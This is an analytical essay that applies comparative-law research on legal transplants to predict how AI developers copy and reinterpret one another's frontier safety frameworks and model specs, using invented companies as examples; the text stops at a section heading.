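# What legal transplant research predicts about AI companies copying each other's safety frameworks

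## Safety frameworks, model specs and the idea of a legal transplant

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that one legal system takes from another. Since the 1970s, comparative lawyers have argued about whether people in the new system follow the rule or ignore it, and whether its meaning changes there. AI companies have recently adopted some borrowed rules too. Since 2023, at least twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many developers promised to publish one (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). A smaller number have published model specs, which describe how a model should behave. Most of this is voluntary, although *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare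 and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. Research on legal transplants may therefore help predict what happens when one company borrows another's safety policy.

### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a company must provide a certain protection if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, and must wait if it cannot yet do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, lists nine recurring elements, but the basic logic takes only a few steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them out fairly clearly. Suppose that an invented company, Larch, has copied OpenAI's text word for word and is finishing an invented model, Heron.

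Larch starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of Larch's threat models, a person with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen and gets the laboratory know-how they lack from Heron. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, the ability is measurable, and the harm is severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria, but political persuasion does not.

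Larch derives a capability threshold from the threat model, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's text has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

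Larch then tests a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools attached, rather than the version customers would get. The testers want to know what a determined attacker could extract from it. The automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from ideation to release, and Larch has decided in advance which scores would suggest that Heron has crossed the threshold. Heron exceeds those scores, but they are not decisive, because OpenAI leaves the finding to "holistic judgment" and the reviewers can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. In this case, the reviewers consider all the evidence and conclude that Heron is High.

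Larch now needs safeguards before it can release Heron. Some protect the model from theft, and others protect the public from people who would misuse it. For the second kind, Larch can train Heron to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people do with it, or limit access to people Larch trusts. For each safeguard, the staff choose how to measure it and what level it must reach, then write up the results and any remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. If hired testers get past Heron's refusals within an afternoon, the safeguard has failed by Larch's own measure, and Larch has to delay the release.

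At the High threshold, Larch may keep developing Heron but may not release it. At the Critical threshold, Larch must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified such safeguards in 2025.

Under OpenAI's rules, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different functions reviews the evidence on Heron. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further, or releasing it on narrower terms, such as access for vetted laboratories only. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outside experts may give opinions but have no vote.

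A marginal-risk clause can also shorten the wait. It lets a developer relax its safeguards, or justify a release, by pointing to what competitors have already released. If a rival puts out a model as dangerous as Heron with weaker protections, Larch may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that the overall risk is not meaningfully greater, publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. The clause has some logic, because Larch's caution protects fewer people once anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But it also makes one company's safeguards depend on what the least careful company in the field does, which is why OpenAI attached conditions to it.

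Other frameworks have different emphases, and Anthropic's has changed considerably. Its first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels with required protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company also pledged to pause if its models outran its safety measures, but it has since abandoned that pledge, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic does commit to delaying its most capable models as needed in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is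 contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In other situations it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, but the board and a separate trust must also approve when marginal risk is a major part of the case for doing so.

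OpenAI's framework is also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at a Critical threshold for the first time. The threshold was the one for cyberattack.

### What a model spec is

A model spec is a developer's published description of how its model should behave, which the developer uses in training. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A spec is meant to shape the model, while a framework is for managers to apply. Larch's spec would require Heron to refuse to help with pathogens, and its framework would require managers to check whether Heron reliably refuses and to withhold it if it does not. A company breaches its framework by, for example, releasing a model too early, while a departure from the spec appears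 in the model's answers, perhaps in one conversation out of many thousands. The two documents overlap, because refusals that a spec requires can count as a safeguard under a framework, and topics can move from one to the other. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, it pointed to its Model Spec, under which it bars the use of its products to manipulate political views.

### Donors, recipients and borrowed words

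The legal system that supplies a rule is the donor, and the one that adopts it is the recipient. Among AI developers, the donors and recipients are companies, and one company can be both. OpenAI notes that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI was therefore a recipient from both companies, in a document that others could copy in turn. Anthropic has wanted to be a donor from the start. On the web page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its goal as setting an example that other companies might draw on, and calls for risk governance that is "exportable".

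The field's vocabulary is looser than these definitions suggest. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, lists reception, transfer, circulation and influence among the competing terms, and remarks that scholars settled on "transplant" for lack of a better term. The surgical metaphor fits poorly because the process is often gradual and nobody directs it.

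A case from the same survey shows why copied wording is weak evidence that the effect was copied too. France enacted its civil code in 1804, and the Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code of 1865 were largely translations of it. From a single article, number 1384, French law developed a comprehensive system of strict liability for damage done by things in a person's custody, meaning that the keeper is liable even without being at fault. Italy and the Netherlands did not, though their codes were much the same. Graziadei observes that interpreters outside France often kept closer to the letter of the code than the French did.

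Comparing only the codes would not have revealed this. Lawyers distinguish law in books, which is what a rule says, from law in action, which is what people do under it. Larch's framework matches OpenAI's word for word, but if the members of its Safety Advisory Group all report to the executive who promised customers a launch date, the same text may well lead to a different decision about Heron. Graziadei writes that a recurring worry about reforms of this kind is whether the new law will work as its supporters expect or merely serve as a façade for other arrangements, and that the answer is "rarely an unqualified yes or no".

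### Testing for protective function

A safety provision matters for its protective function, the effect its drafters intended it to have on conduct, rather than for its wording. The protective function of Heron's High threshold is a delay that lasts until the safeguards work. Three tests help establish whether a provision still has its protective function after a company copies or revises it.

The easiest check is whether the provision is present at all. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found measures to protect deployed models in all of them, but conditions for halting development in only eight. Such counts are quick to make and anyone can verify them, but they don't measure how strong a provision is, and a company can keep a heading while weakening everything under it.

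A harder test is whether the provision is specific enough that someone could describe an act that would plainly violate it. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that haste was making the evaluations worse. Whether or not that explanation is convincing, an outsider can see what the company promised, by how much it missed, and what it changed. The current policy also covers the case where a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but adds that it will not necessarily delay anything. It is hard to picture what evidence would prove that a company had broken that promise.

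The most important test is whether the provision changes a decision, by leading the company to delay a release, restrict access or pay for a safeguard when it would otherwise have done none of these. Applying the test requires guessing what would have happened without the provision, and companies seldom publish enough information to guess well. If Larch holds Heron back for eight weeks to repair its refusals, the framework seems to have worked. But if a late data centre would have delayed Heron by eight weeks anyway, the framework had no effect on the release date, and outsiders can't distinguish the two cases. A company with no halting provision may also hold a model back out of prudence or fear of lawsuits, and its framework deserves no credit for that.

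### From civil codes to company policies

No published study appears to apply transplant theory to safety frameworks or model specs. Every prediction about AI companies in the following sections is therefore an inference from other research, mainly on how law moves between countries and how organisations behave under outside pressure.

The inference has some support, because comparative lawyers also study rules that are not backed by force, including voluntary standards that spread through experts and admired examples. The most famous reception, that of Roman law in medieval Europe, began around 1070 in the lecture rooms of Bologna. At that time, according to Graziadei, no political power had yet sanctioned the revived texts.

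Two differences between countries and AI companies should still lower confidence in the comparison. Countries have courts, which can hold a government to an interpretation of a rule that it dislikes, whereas a company usually interprets its own voluntary framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls about what the policy means. Company frameworks can also change much faster than laws. Italy's borrowed code of 1865 stayed in force until 1942, long enough for judges and scholars to develop it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A borrowed clause may change before anyone can learn whether it has become established at the company that adopted it.

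## The view that rules travel easily

The simplest prediction about copied rules comes from Alan Watson, a scholar of Roman law. In *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974), he argued that societies take most of their law from other societies, so most rules operate somewhere very different from the place that produced them. Many lawyers, by contrast, thought of law as the spirit of a people, which would make borrowing rare. Watson's examples run from the ancient Near East to Puritan New England and modern New Zealand. He did not think every legal advance needs a foreign source. His example is the late Roman Republic, which absorbed a great deal of Greek culture and transformed its own law without making that law Greek.

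### Why lawyers borrow

The argument starts from Watson's claim, in *Authority of Law; and Law*, that governments mostly want to stay in power and seldom take much interest in private law, the rules on matters such as contracts, property and injuries. Governments leave these rules to judges and legal scholars, who have no formal power to legislate.

People in that position need to justify what they decide. A judge can't say "This is my decision, because I like the result", so they look for an authority, first at home and then abroad. Some lawyers invent an authority. When one school of Roman jurists wanted to treat barter as a kind of sale, it had no legal source, so it cited Homer. The rival school replied with a different passage of Homer.

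The need for authority also affects which legal system lawyers borrow from. They come to regard one system, such as the law of the emperor Justinian, the French civil code or, in Latin America, the Chilean code drafted by Andrés Bello, as the most suitable source. They borrow from it even where it fits badly. Courts in Scotland and South Africa turned to Roman law on navigable rivers, although Rome had a different climate and geography and, in Watson's view, nobody could know what the Roman rule had been.

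Borrowing also takes little effort. In a later chapter also called *Legal Transplants*, Watson remarks that borrowing saves lawmakers from having to think, though it may serve neither society at large nor its ruling elite.

Finally, a rule that came from a respected source is hard to remove. Under the *lex Aquilia*, an early Roman statute on damage to property, someone who killed a slave owed the owner the slave's highest value in the past year. If another person had injured the slave a few months earlier and already paid for it, the owner collected twice for the same loss. The jurists could have asked the emperor for a ruling to replace the statute, but they earned their reputations by interpreting law rather than reforming it, so they narrowed the meaning of "killing" instead. Centuries later, Justinian's compilers preserved the resulting distinction, even though the court procedure that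 had given it a purpose no longer existed.

If all this is right, the fact that a country has a rule is weak evidence that it needs the rule. Watson calls this lack of any necessary connection between a society and its law "chaos".

### Roman law in Europe

Watson's main example is the reception of Roman law, and he stresses how odd the borrowed text was. The Byzantine emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation included the Digest, a collection of extracts from Roman jurists, and the Institutes, a first-year textbook that also had the force of law. The Digest was in Latin, which most educated Byzantines could not easily read. The jurists were pagans, and nearly all of them had died some three centuries earlier. The empire was fiercely Christian, yet the word "god" occurs in only twelve of the Digest's texts. Much of the Digest's material on public administration was also long out of date.

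These defects helped the text to spread. Watson thinks a Greek compilation could not have spread in western Europe, because hardly anyone there knew Greek at the time. The Institutes gave newcomers a systematic introduction. If the compilation had reflected Byzantine politics and Orthodox belief, Catholic Europe would have found it much harder to use. This complicates the idea that lawyers borrow regardless of fit. Roman law did not have to suit medieval Europe closely, but it helped that so little of it clashed.

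Universities did much to spread Roman law. They trained the judges, administrators and advocates of continental Europe in it, as Graziadei describes, and those lawyers brought its ideas into church law, feudal law and local custom. They also changed it when they saw good reason to, and it never fully displaced competing bodies of law. England adopted much less Roman law, perhaps because it already had strong central courts, staffed by lawyers who had mostly learned their trade in practice.

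The reception also preserved some Roman terms whose meaning had changed. In Rome, *mandatum* was a contract to do something for another person without payment. If the parties intended payment in money, the contract was normally one of hire. The drafters of the French code of 1804 kept mandate as a separate contract but made its defining feature optional, since it was gratuitous "unless there is agreement to the contrary". A nineteenth-century commentator whom Watson quotes explained that by then people usually paid for such services.

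### The Swiss code in Turkey

Roman law spread over centuries, whereas Turkey replaced its civil law almost at once. The new republic abolished the caliphate in 1924 and brought the Swiss Civil Code of 1907 into force on 4 October 1926 without major alterations, according to swissinfo.ch's *Turkey’s civil code is based on a Swiss model* (2006). The main draftsman, Mahmut Esat Bozkurt, had studied law in Switzerland, which most scholars consider the main reason for choosing the Swiss code.

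Besides the pull of prestige and familiarity, an international convention obliged Turkey to establish a modern legal system, as Aslan notes in *Rückfahrkarte* (2005). *'Receiving' the Swiss Civil Code* (2010) describes the Turkish text as a nuanced translation that served the government's own programme, so the copying was less mechanical than it looks.

Atamer finds no major changes to the text of the code before 1980. After that the legislature amended it and the Constitutional Court struck down several articles, partly because the code's family law had fallen behind social values. A revised code followed in 2002.

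But Aslan concludes that the population largely ignored the Swiss rules on marriage. Comparative lawyers who met in Istanbul in 1955 argued over whether Turkey had received the Swiss legal system or only the Swiss code, and *Types of Reception* (Rheinstein, 1956) reports that they reached no final answer. Turkey is therefore strong evidence that a text can move quickly into a very different society and stay there for decades, though its experience with the marriage rules gives little reason to expect that behaviour will follow.

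### What Watson does and does not claim

None of this refutes Watson, who claims that rules can move but not that they have the same effects afterwards. He accepts that a borrowed rule may change a lot in its new setting, though he expects traces of the original to survive, sometimes for centuries. His critic Pierre Legrand argues that a rule can't move at all, because its meaning doesn't move with it.

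Watson's position on what causes legal change is less clear. Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, cites the legal scholar William Ewald's distinction between a "strong Watson", who holds that law always develops through borrowing, independently of social needs, and a "weak Watson", who holds only that this sometimes happens. The strong version is implausible, but the examples above support the weak version well, and it is enough to make a prediction about AI companies.

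Watson counts a transplant as successful when its text survives, and a natural objection is that this makes success too easy. By that standard, the Swiss marriage rules succeeded in Turkey even while couples disregarded them. Watson concedes part of this, writing that a law which everyone ignores "scarcely deserves the name of law". But he replies that he is explaining where rules come from and why they last, and a rule that survives despite fitting badly is some of his best evidence. He also thinks that two countries with the same rule become considerably more alike, even if they never apply it identically.

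That answer is reasonable for a legal historian but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a copied safeguard will protect anybody, because the theory is equally consistent with a safeguard that works and one that nobody follows.

### Evidence from company law

Spamann looked for copying more systematically, in the company and securities law of 32 countries outside the main Western legal centres. Nine, including Ireland, India and Kenya, belong to the English common-law family. The other 23 follow the French tradition: four in Latin America, three in North Africa and sixteen African states with uniform business laws. He examined leading textbooks and the history of statutes, noting which foreign sources they cited, where their authors and drafters had trained, and whether one country had copied another's text outright. He did not calculate the share of matching words, because changing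 one per cent of a statute could reverse its meaning.

The copying was extensive. Kenya's Companies Act of 1962 was largely a verbatim copy of the British act of 1948. The Australian state of Victoria based its 1961 act on the same British act. Malaysia based its 1965 act on Victoria's, and Singapore's 1967 act was identical to Malaysia's. When Singapore later copied Australian securities law, its drafters forgot to change the Australian paragraph number in a cross-reference.

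Countries also tended to copy within their own legal family. In the nine common-law countries, Spamann found no mention of sources from outside the common-law world. French-speaking Africa relied on French law, while Latin America drew on both Europe and the United States. The leading American, French and German textbooks did not cite foreign law, so the borrowing ran mostly one way.

Several of his cases suggest that access matters at least as much as quality. Under American occupation, Japan rewrote its company law to follow an Illinois statute because the American officials involved happened to be Illinois attorneys. French consultants wrote a requirement for notaries into the company law of Laos, which had no notaries. But recipients sometimes consider fit. In 2002 a Singaporean committee recommended adopting Britain's next companies act before Britain had finished writing it. The committee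 also considered Delaware law but rejected it, partly because Singapore lacked the American means of enforcing it.

One likely channel is education, since many of the textbook authors and drafters had studied in the donor country. Spamann tested this with data on foreign students in ten popular host countries, averaged over 2001 to 2005 and covering 2,030 pairs of sending and receiving countries. He regressed the logarithm of student numbers on whether the two countries shared a legal family. The coefficient was 0.83, which means that a host in the sending country's legal family received about 2.29 (e^0.83) times as many students as a host in a different family. The ratio rose to 3.3 after he controlled for each host's overall popularity.

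Most of that effect came from colonial history. Students were about 25 times as likely to go to their country's former colonial power as elsewhere. Once that link is taken into account, sharing a legal family raised student numbers by only about 40 per cent. The figures also cover students of every subject, not just law. They show a plausible way for legal ideas to spread, but they don't measure how much law spread that way.

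A harder difficulty is what social scientists call Galton's problem. Two countries may have similar rules because one copied the other, or because both reacted separately to the same circumstances. Verbatim text and stray paragraph numbers show that wording was copied, but not whether copying explains similarities in how the law works in practice. On practice, Spamann argues only that copying English law makes Ghana's legal system more like England's than Senegal's is, not that it makes Ghana's system identical to England's.

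### The prediction for AI companies

The people who draft safety frameworks are in some ways like Watson's jurists. They have to defend a capability threshold to executives, governments and critics, usually without a statute to support it, and they can easily cite a respected competitor's threshold. A chief executive, unlike a judge, could announce a rule without giving a reason, but Watson finds that even legislators, who need no outside authority, tend to claim one.

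If his account carries over, safety frameworks should spread quickly and widely, and recipients should keep much of the donor's wording. Recipients should copy the most prestigious developer, even when another company has models or customers more like their own. Differences in size, business model and technical capacity should affect the text little. Some clauses should therefore fit the recipient badly, as the notaries did in Laos. If Larch, the invented company, let anyone download Heron and run it on their own computers, a copied promise to monitor how customers use the model would be close to meaningless. On this view, Larch might well keep the promise anyway.

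The expectation that companies will copy quickly is the least secure part of this view. Spamann notes that countries often copy other countries' laws only after a long delay. The expectation therefore rests on an assumption from outside the legal research, that a company can adopt a short public document far more easily than a parliament can pass a code.

The prediction would fail if most developers wrote their frameworks largely from scratch, borrowed mainly from companies in similar circumstances, or routinely rewrote what they took to suit their own products. To test it fairly, researchers need to decide which developers are prestigious before they look at who copied whom, or the most copied company will count as the most prestigious by definition. They also need to distinguish copying from independent similarity, a difficulty known as Galton's problem, because many developers made the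 same promises at the Seoul summit and could have arrived at similar headings on their own. Distinctive phrases, unusual definitions and leftover mistakes are better evidence of copying than a shared table of contents.

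## The view that copied rules change their meaning

Matching phrases can prove that one company copied another's text, but Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer at the Sorbonne, thinks that copying a text transfers almost nothing that matters. In *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, a translation of his 1997 English article, he argues that legal transplants cannot happen.

Legrand regards lawyers' habits of thought as part of the rules, and he was arguing against Watson's view that rules move easily between societies. Watson had discussed an attempt to unify English and Scottish contract law. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission reported that the two teams brought opposed habits of thought even to what had looked like common ground. Watson found this too academic. He wrote that the rules were already similar, and that practising lawyers and businesspeople noticed differences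 in rules rather than in habits of thought.

### Legrand's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule consists of words and a meaning. A string of words that nobody understands in any particular way is not yet a rule.
2. The meaning comes from the people who interpret the words, and their culture shapes how they do it.
3. That culture does not travel with the words.
4. Therefore, what arrives in the new country is a different rule.

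Legrand argues that a rule consists of both its words and their meaning. If one country has words *a* with meaning *x* and another has words *a* with meaning *y*, the two countries have different rules. He writes that, at best, "a meaningless form of words" moves from one country to the other, a phrase the New Zealand law lecturer Jamieson quotes from the English original.

His main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1982. The judges held that anyone bringing a public-law case had to use a special procedure, the application for judicial review, instead of an ordinary lawsuit. English courts therefore had to separate public law from private law, as French courts had long done. In nineteenth-century France, that division was part of a system that included a distinct state administration, judges who understood administration, and a procedure in which judges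 led the inquiry. England had none of these, and its lawyers began a long debate about which cases were public and which were private.

The example is good evidence that an imported idea can change, but weaker evidence that culture caused the change, because the missing institutions explain most of the trouble without reference to an English mentality.

### Testing the premises

Few people would deny that a rule needs a meaning, but it is hard to decide how much the meaning has to change before the rule becomes a different one. If every change of meaning creates a new rule, the French replaced Article 1384 of their civil code when they read strict liability into it, even though they hadn't borrowed it from another country. Legrand's claim that transplants are "impossible" would then apply to ordinary domestic legal development as much as to borrowing.

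The premise about culture is partly right. Law students do absorb values and assumptions along with doctrine, and Legrand thinks the process starts much earlier, describing every English child as a common lawyer in the making. But he also grants that some meaning comes from the words themselves, before anyone interprets them. This is a large concession, because that meaning can be copied along with the words. A foreign reader has little to add to a duty to file a report within thirty days, but a great deal to add to a duty to act reasonably. A shared culture also doesn't settle what a text will come to mean. Graziadei finds that interpretations of the French code were no more predictable in France than abroad.

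Watson also objects to Legrand's use of a remark by the critic Walter Benjamin, that *Brot* means something different to a German than *pain* does to a French person, although both words translate as "bread". Watson answers that *pain* also means different things to a poor village housewife and a rich Parisian businessman. Likewise, a ban on cocaine means one thing to a small dealer who sees the trade as his only way out of the ghetto, and another to a recreational user or the police. If a difference in outlook is enough to make a different rule, people in the same town don't share their rules either.

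Legrand partly answers this by saying that judges, professors and others within a country compete over what a rule means, and that the winning interpretation gives the rule a relatively fixed meaning. The dealer and the police officer may feel differently about the ban, but the same courts decide what counts as possession for both of them. This seems right, though it makes shared meaning depend more on someone having the authority to settle disputes than on a national culture.

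The weakest premise of this view is that culture stays behind when a rule is copied. Legrand quotes the writer Eva Hoffman, who says that carrying a single word across without distortion would require carrying the whole language around it, and even the audience. But lawyers often train in the country whose law they copy, as the draftsman of Turkey's civil code did, so some of the audience does travel. Watson adds that working with the same statute may lead lawyers in different countries to think more alike.

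*Law, Language and Knowledge*, a later defence of the cultural view, argues more cautiously that a borrowed rule can work uniformly in both places only if both share the same frame of meaning. Some pairs of countries will come much closer to this than others, so the impossibility of transplants becomes a matter of degree. Legrand doesn't measure the degree. He says that Roman, French and Prussian rules on sale must have differed because the three cultures did, but admits that he is arguing this before any empirical demonstration.

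### Two meanings of "transplant"

Watson thinks that he and Legrand are largely "talking at cross-purposes". Watson counts any copying of another society's rules, concepts or structures as a transplant, while Legrand would count it only if the meaning arrived intact. Watson compares a borrowed rule to the tomato seedlings he grows and sells. The buyer's garden has different soil, fertiliser and sunlight, and the plant may flourish or wither there, but Watson still considers it transplanted.

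Watson also complains that Legrand treats his theory as if it covered only rules, when societies borrow larger things too. William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the eighteenth-century account of English law, took its structure mainly from Dionysius Gothofredus's attempt to set out the structure of Justinian's *Institutes*. An order of topics can probably survive a change of culture better than the meaning of a word like "reasonable".

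Much of the disagreement between Watson and Legrand is therefore about terminology. They also disagree about whether shared rules bring legal systems closer together, which is a factual question. Watson believes they do, while Legrand regards borrowed wording as little more than a quotation from a foreign author. Neither offers a way to predict which rules will change most.

### Good faith in British contract law

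*Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) comes closer to providing one. Gunther Teubner, a legal sociologist, objects that Legrand treats a culture as a single whole in which every part reflects every other, and cannot explain why many rules have moved between Western societies quickly and smoothly. He also thinks Watson pays too little attention to the outside pressures that lead lawyers to borrow. Teubner instead asks which particular parts of society a rule is connected to.

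His example is the duty of good faith. A 1993 European directive required member states to protect consumers from unfair contract terms, and Britain implemented it the following year. Under the new rules, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), British judges had refused to recognise a duty of good faith, calling it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" and unworkable in practice.

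German courts, by contrast, had spent most of a century developing the idea of good faith, which they call *Treu und Glauben*. They used it to add duties to a contract, such as a duty to share information, and to stop people from abusing their contractual rights. They even used it to rewrite contracts after an upheaval neither side had foreseen. Professors arranged the decisions into an elaborate system, and judges were expected to respect it.

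Teubner predicted that British courts would not reproduce this system. Because they tend to reason from the facts of particular cases, he expected them to work out what good faith requires of a landlord and tenant, or a doctor and patient, without building a general theory. This part of his argument is close to Legrand's point about legal culture.

The two countries' economies make the difference larger. German companies relied on long-term finance, cooperative labour relations and lasting ties with suppliers. These arrangements required trust, and a legal duty to cooperate protected people who had trusted the wrong partner. Britain had shorter-term finance, stronger managers and more competition between firms. Teubner thought British business would react to a German-style duty of cooperation with "cool indifference", and that good faith would have a real effect there only if judges turned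 it into a prohibition that limited how far a powerful company could go.

An earlier British case suggests how differently the British and German systems could treat the same contract. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a seed merchant relied on a clause limiting its liability to a farmer. Merchants throughout the trade had used similar clauses for years, and the House of Lords counted this against the clause because farmers had no competing terms to choose from. In Germany, trade associations routinely drafted standard terms for whole markets, and under German good-faith rules it made no difference whether an association or a single firm had written them.

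### Why both sides change

Teubner calls an imported rule a legal irritant because it provokes unpredictable changes in the system that receives it. He dislikes the word "transplant" because it suggests only two outcomes, rejection or acceptance. He expects the rule and its surroundings to change each other.

If a British court strikes out a clause that limits a seller's liability, lawyers will fit the decision into their existing categories, which changes the meaning of good faith a little. Sellers care more about what the decision costs them, and may raise prices, take out insurance or draft a subtler clause. The courts must then decide whether the subtler clause is fair, and their answer changes the rule again. The process may eventually settle, but nobody could have predicted the result from the directive.

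This is also why Teubner expects some rules to change more than others. He builds on the comparative lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund, who placed legal institutions on a spectrum. At one end, a rule moves almost like a carburettor from one engine to another, while at the other it is so tied to local politics that it can hardly be moved. Kahn-Freund put collective labour law near the second end and called Britain's imports of it from the United States a misuse of comparative law. Teubner extends the idea to rules tied to business, technology, health and science.

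If a rule has only loose ties to fields outside the law, lawyers can largely decide its new meaning among themselves, though they will still adapt it to their own style of reasoning. If the ties are tight, people in those fields must change their behaviour too, and they respond to profit, votes or scientific results rather than to legal argument. The two groups then adjust to each other by different standards, so the outcome is much harder to predict.

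Teubner's account of Britain is mostly a forecast, and he describes parts of it as a guess. *The concept of good faith* notes that English lawyers often say "acting in bad faith" where most continental lawyers would say "acting contrary to good faith". That fits his idea of good faith as a prohibition, but a habit of speech is weak evidence. His general theory is also hard to refute because it allows for rejection, the collapse of the old arrangement or a long process of mutual change. Only a tightly connected rule that took hold without changing would count clearly against it. The comparison between tight and loose ties is more useful because the facts could easily contradict it.

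### Plea bargaining in translation

*From Legal Transplants to Legal Translations* (Langer, 2004) examined how Germany, Italy, Argentina and France introduced versions of American plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty and gives up the right to a trial in return for a lighter charge or sentence. All four countries have civil-law systems, the continental tradition based on codes.

Plea bargaining makes sense in the United States because Americans treat a criminal case as a dispute between prosecution and defence before a passive judge or jury. If the defendant admits guilt, the dispute is over. Civil-law countries have tended to treat a case as an official investigation into the truth. A confession may help the investigators, but *Quince años después* (Langer 2018) explains that it cannot end the case by itself. An American plea therefore has no exact counterpart in such a system.

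Máximo Langer proposes "translation" as a better metaphor than "transplant". The Spanish edition of his study, *De los trasplantes legales a las traducciones legales* (2018), traces the changes to several causes. Reformers deliberately altered the American model. Differences between the two kinds of procedure forced other changes. Some judges and lawyers also resisted, either because bargaining threatened their powers or because it offended their idea of justice. Armin Engländer warned that the new metaphor could also mislead, since people usually expect a good translation to preserve the original meaning.

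The versions differ mainly in who has power over the outcome. In Germany, according to *The Turn to Confession Bargaining in German Criminal Procedure*, the defence lawyer negotiates with the trial judge, offering a confession in exchange for a milder sentence. Langer describes this judge as a kind of manager whose job is to deal with cases quickly. In France, the prosecutor proposes a sentence, the defendant accepts it with a lawyer present, and a judge must approve it. Researchers there have found no bargaining over the charges. Because each country translated the American practice in its own way, Langer expected their once fairly similar systems to diverge.

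His later work complicates this picture. In *Plea Bargaining, Conviction Without Trial, and the Global Administratization of Criminal Convictions*, Langer (2021) surveyed 60 jurisdictions and found that, by 2018, 57 had adopted some way of convicting people without a trial. He argues that these procedures, despite their variation, all give police and prosecutors more say in who is convicted and remove the protections of a trial. In France, the hearing at which a judge approves the sentence may last two or three minutes, and judges refuse approval in at most 3.3 per cent of cases.

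Langer looked for procedures that avoid a trial, so that part of their common effect follows from how he chose his cases. Some of the procedures are also not American imports, including the penal order, a written procedure for minor offences that Germany already had in 1877. But the shift of power to prosecutors doesn't follow from the definition alone, and several French studies found it independently. A borrowed institution can apparently keep much of its practical effect even when its details and lawyers' understanding of it change, which Legrand's theory largely rules out.

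### The prediction for AI companies

This view predicts that companies will use the same terms in their safety frameworks but apply them differently. Watson's prediction about the wording could also be true. The differences in application should be largest where a term depends on the company's own judgement, as "adequate safeguards" does, and smallest for deadlines and numerical limits. "Severe" falls in between. OpenAI attaches figures for deaths and economic losses to it, but reviewers still have to judge whether a particular model could contribute to harm on that scale.

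Suppose that Larch and a second invented company, Alder, have copied the same framework. Outside testers need three days to get past each model's refusals. Larch's reviewers trained as software engineers and are used to fixing faults after release. They find the safeguards adequate because they can repair a weakness within hours. Alder's reviewers used to run laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens, where an escaped germ can't be recaptured, so they decide to delay release. Neither group has misread the framework, but the copied sentence now protects the public less at Larch.

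Under Teubner's theory, the effect of a copied clause depends on the company's business as well as the reviewers' backgrounds. If Alder sells to a few dozen vetted laboratories and Larch to millions of consumers, a strict reading costs Larch far more. Even a precise clause can have unexpected results when so much money depends on it. If the framework requires a full evaluation for each new model, Larch's product managers may start releasing many small updates, none of which counts as new. The safety staff may then redefine "new model", and both the clause and the company will have changed. A duty to publish a log of revisions should cause less trouble, because hardly anyone outside the safety team has to act differently.

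The meaning of copied terms may differ less between companies than between countries, because safety staff who move between employers, read the same research and use the same outside testers may come to share much of their understanding of these terms. But no common court can correct a company that starts to interpret them differently.

A fair test would be to give safety reviewers at several companies the same framework wording and the same file on an imaginary model, then ask whether the model crosses the threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. The prediction would fail if reviewers from different companies disagreed no more than reviewers within one company do. The comparison within companies is needed because some disagreement exists everywhere, as Watson's point about the village housewife and the businessman shows. Finding that companies diverged as much over deadlines and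 numerical limits as over "adequate safeguards" would also count against the prediction. Researchers would have to decide which terms require judgement before seeing the answers, because otherwise they could put any disputed term in that group afterwards.

Real release decisions are harder to interpret. If Alder delays a model and Larch releases one, Alder may have read the shared wording more strictly, or it may have built a more dangerous model.

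## The view that success depends on the recipient

Alder may also have been better prepared to use the framework. Some researchers think the success of a borrowed law depends more on the recipient's preparation and circumstances than on the law's quality or the country it came from.

### Rules that redistribute power

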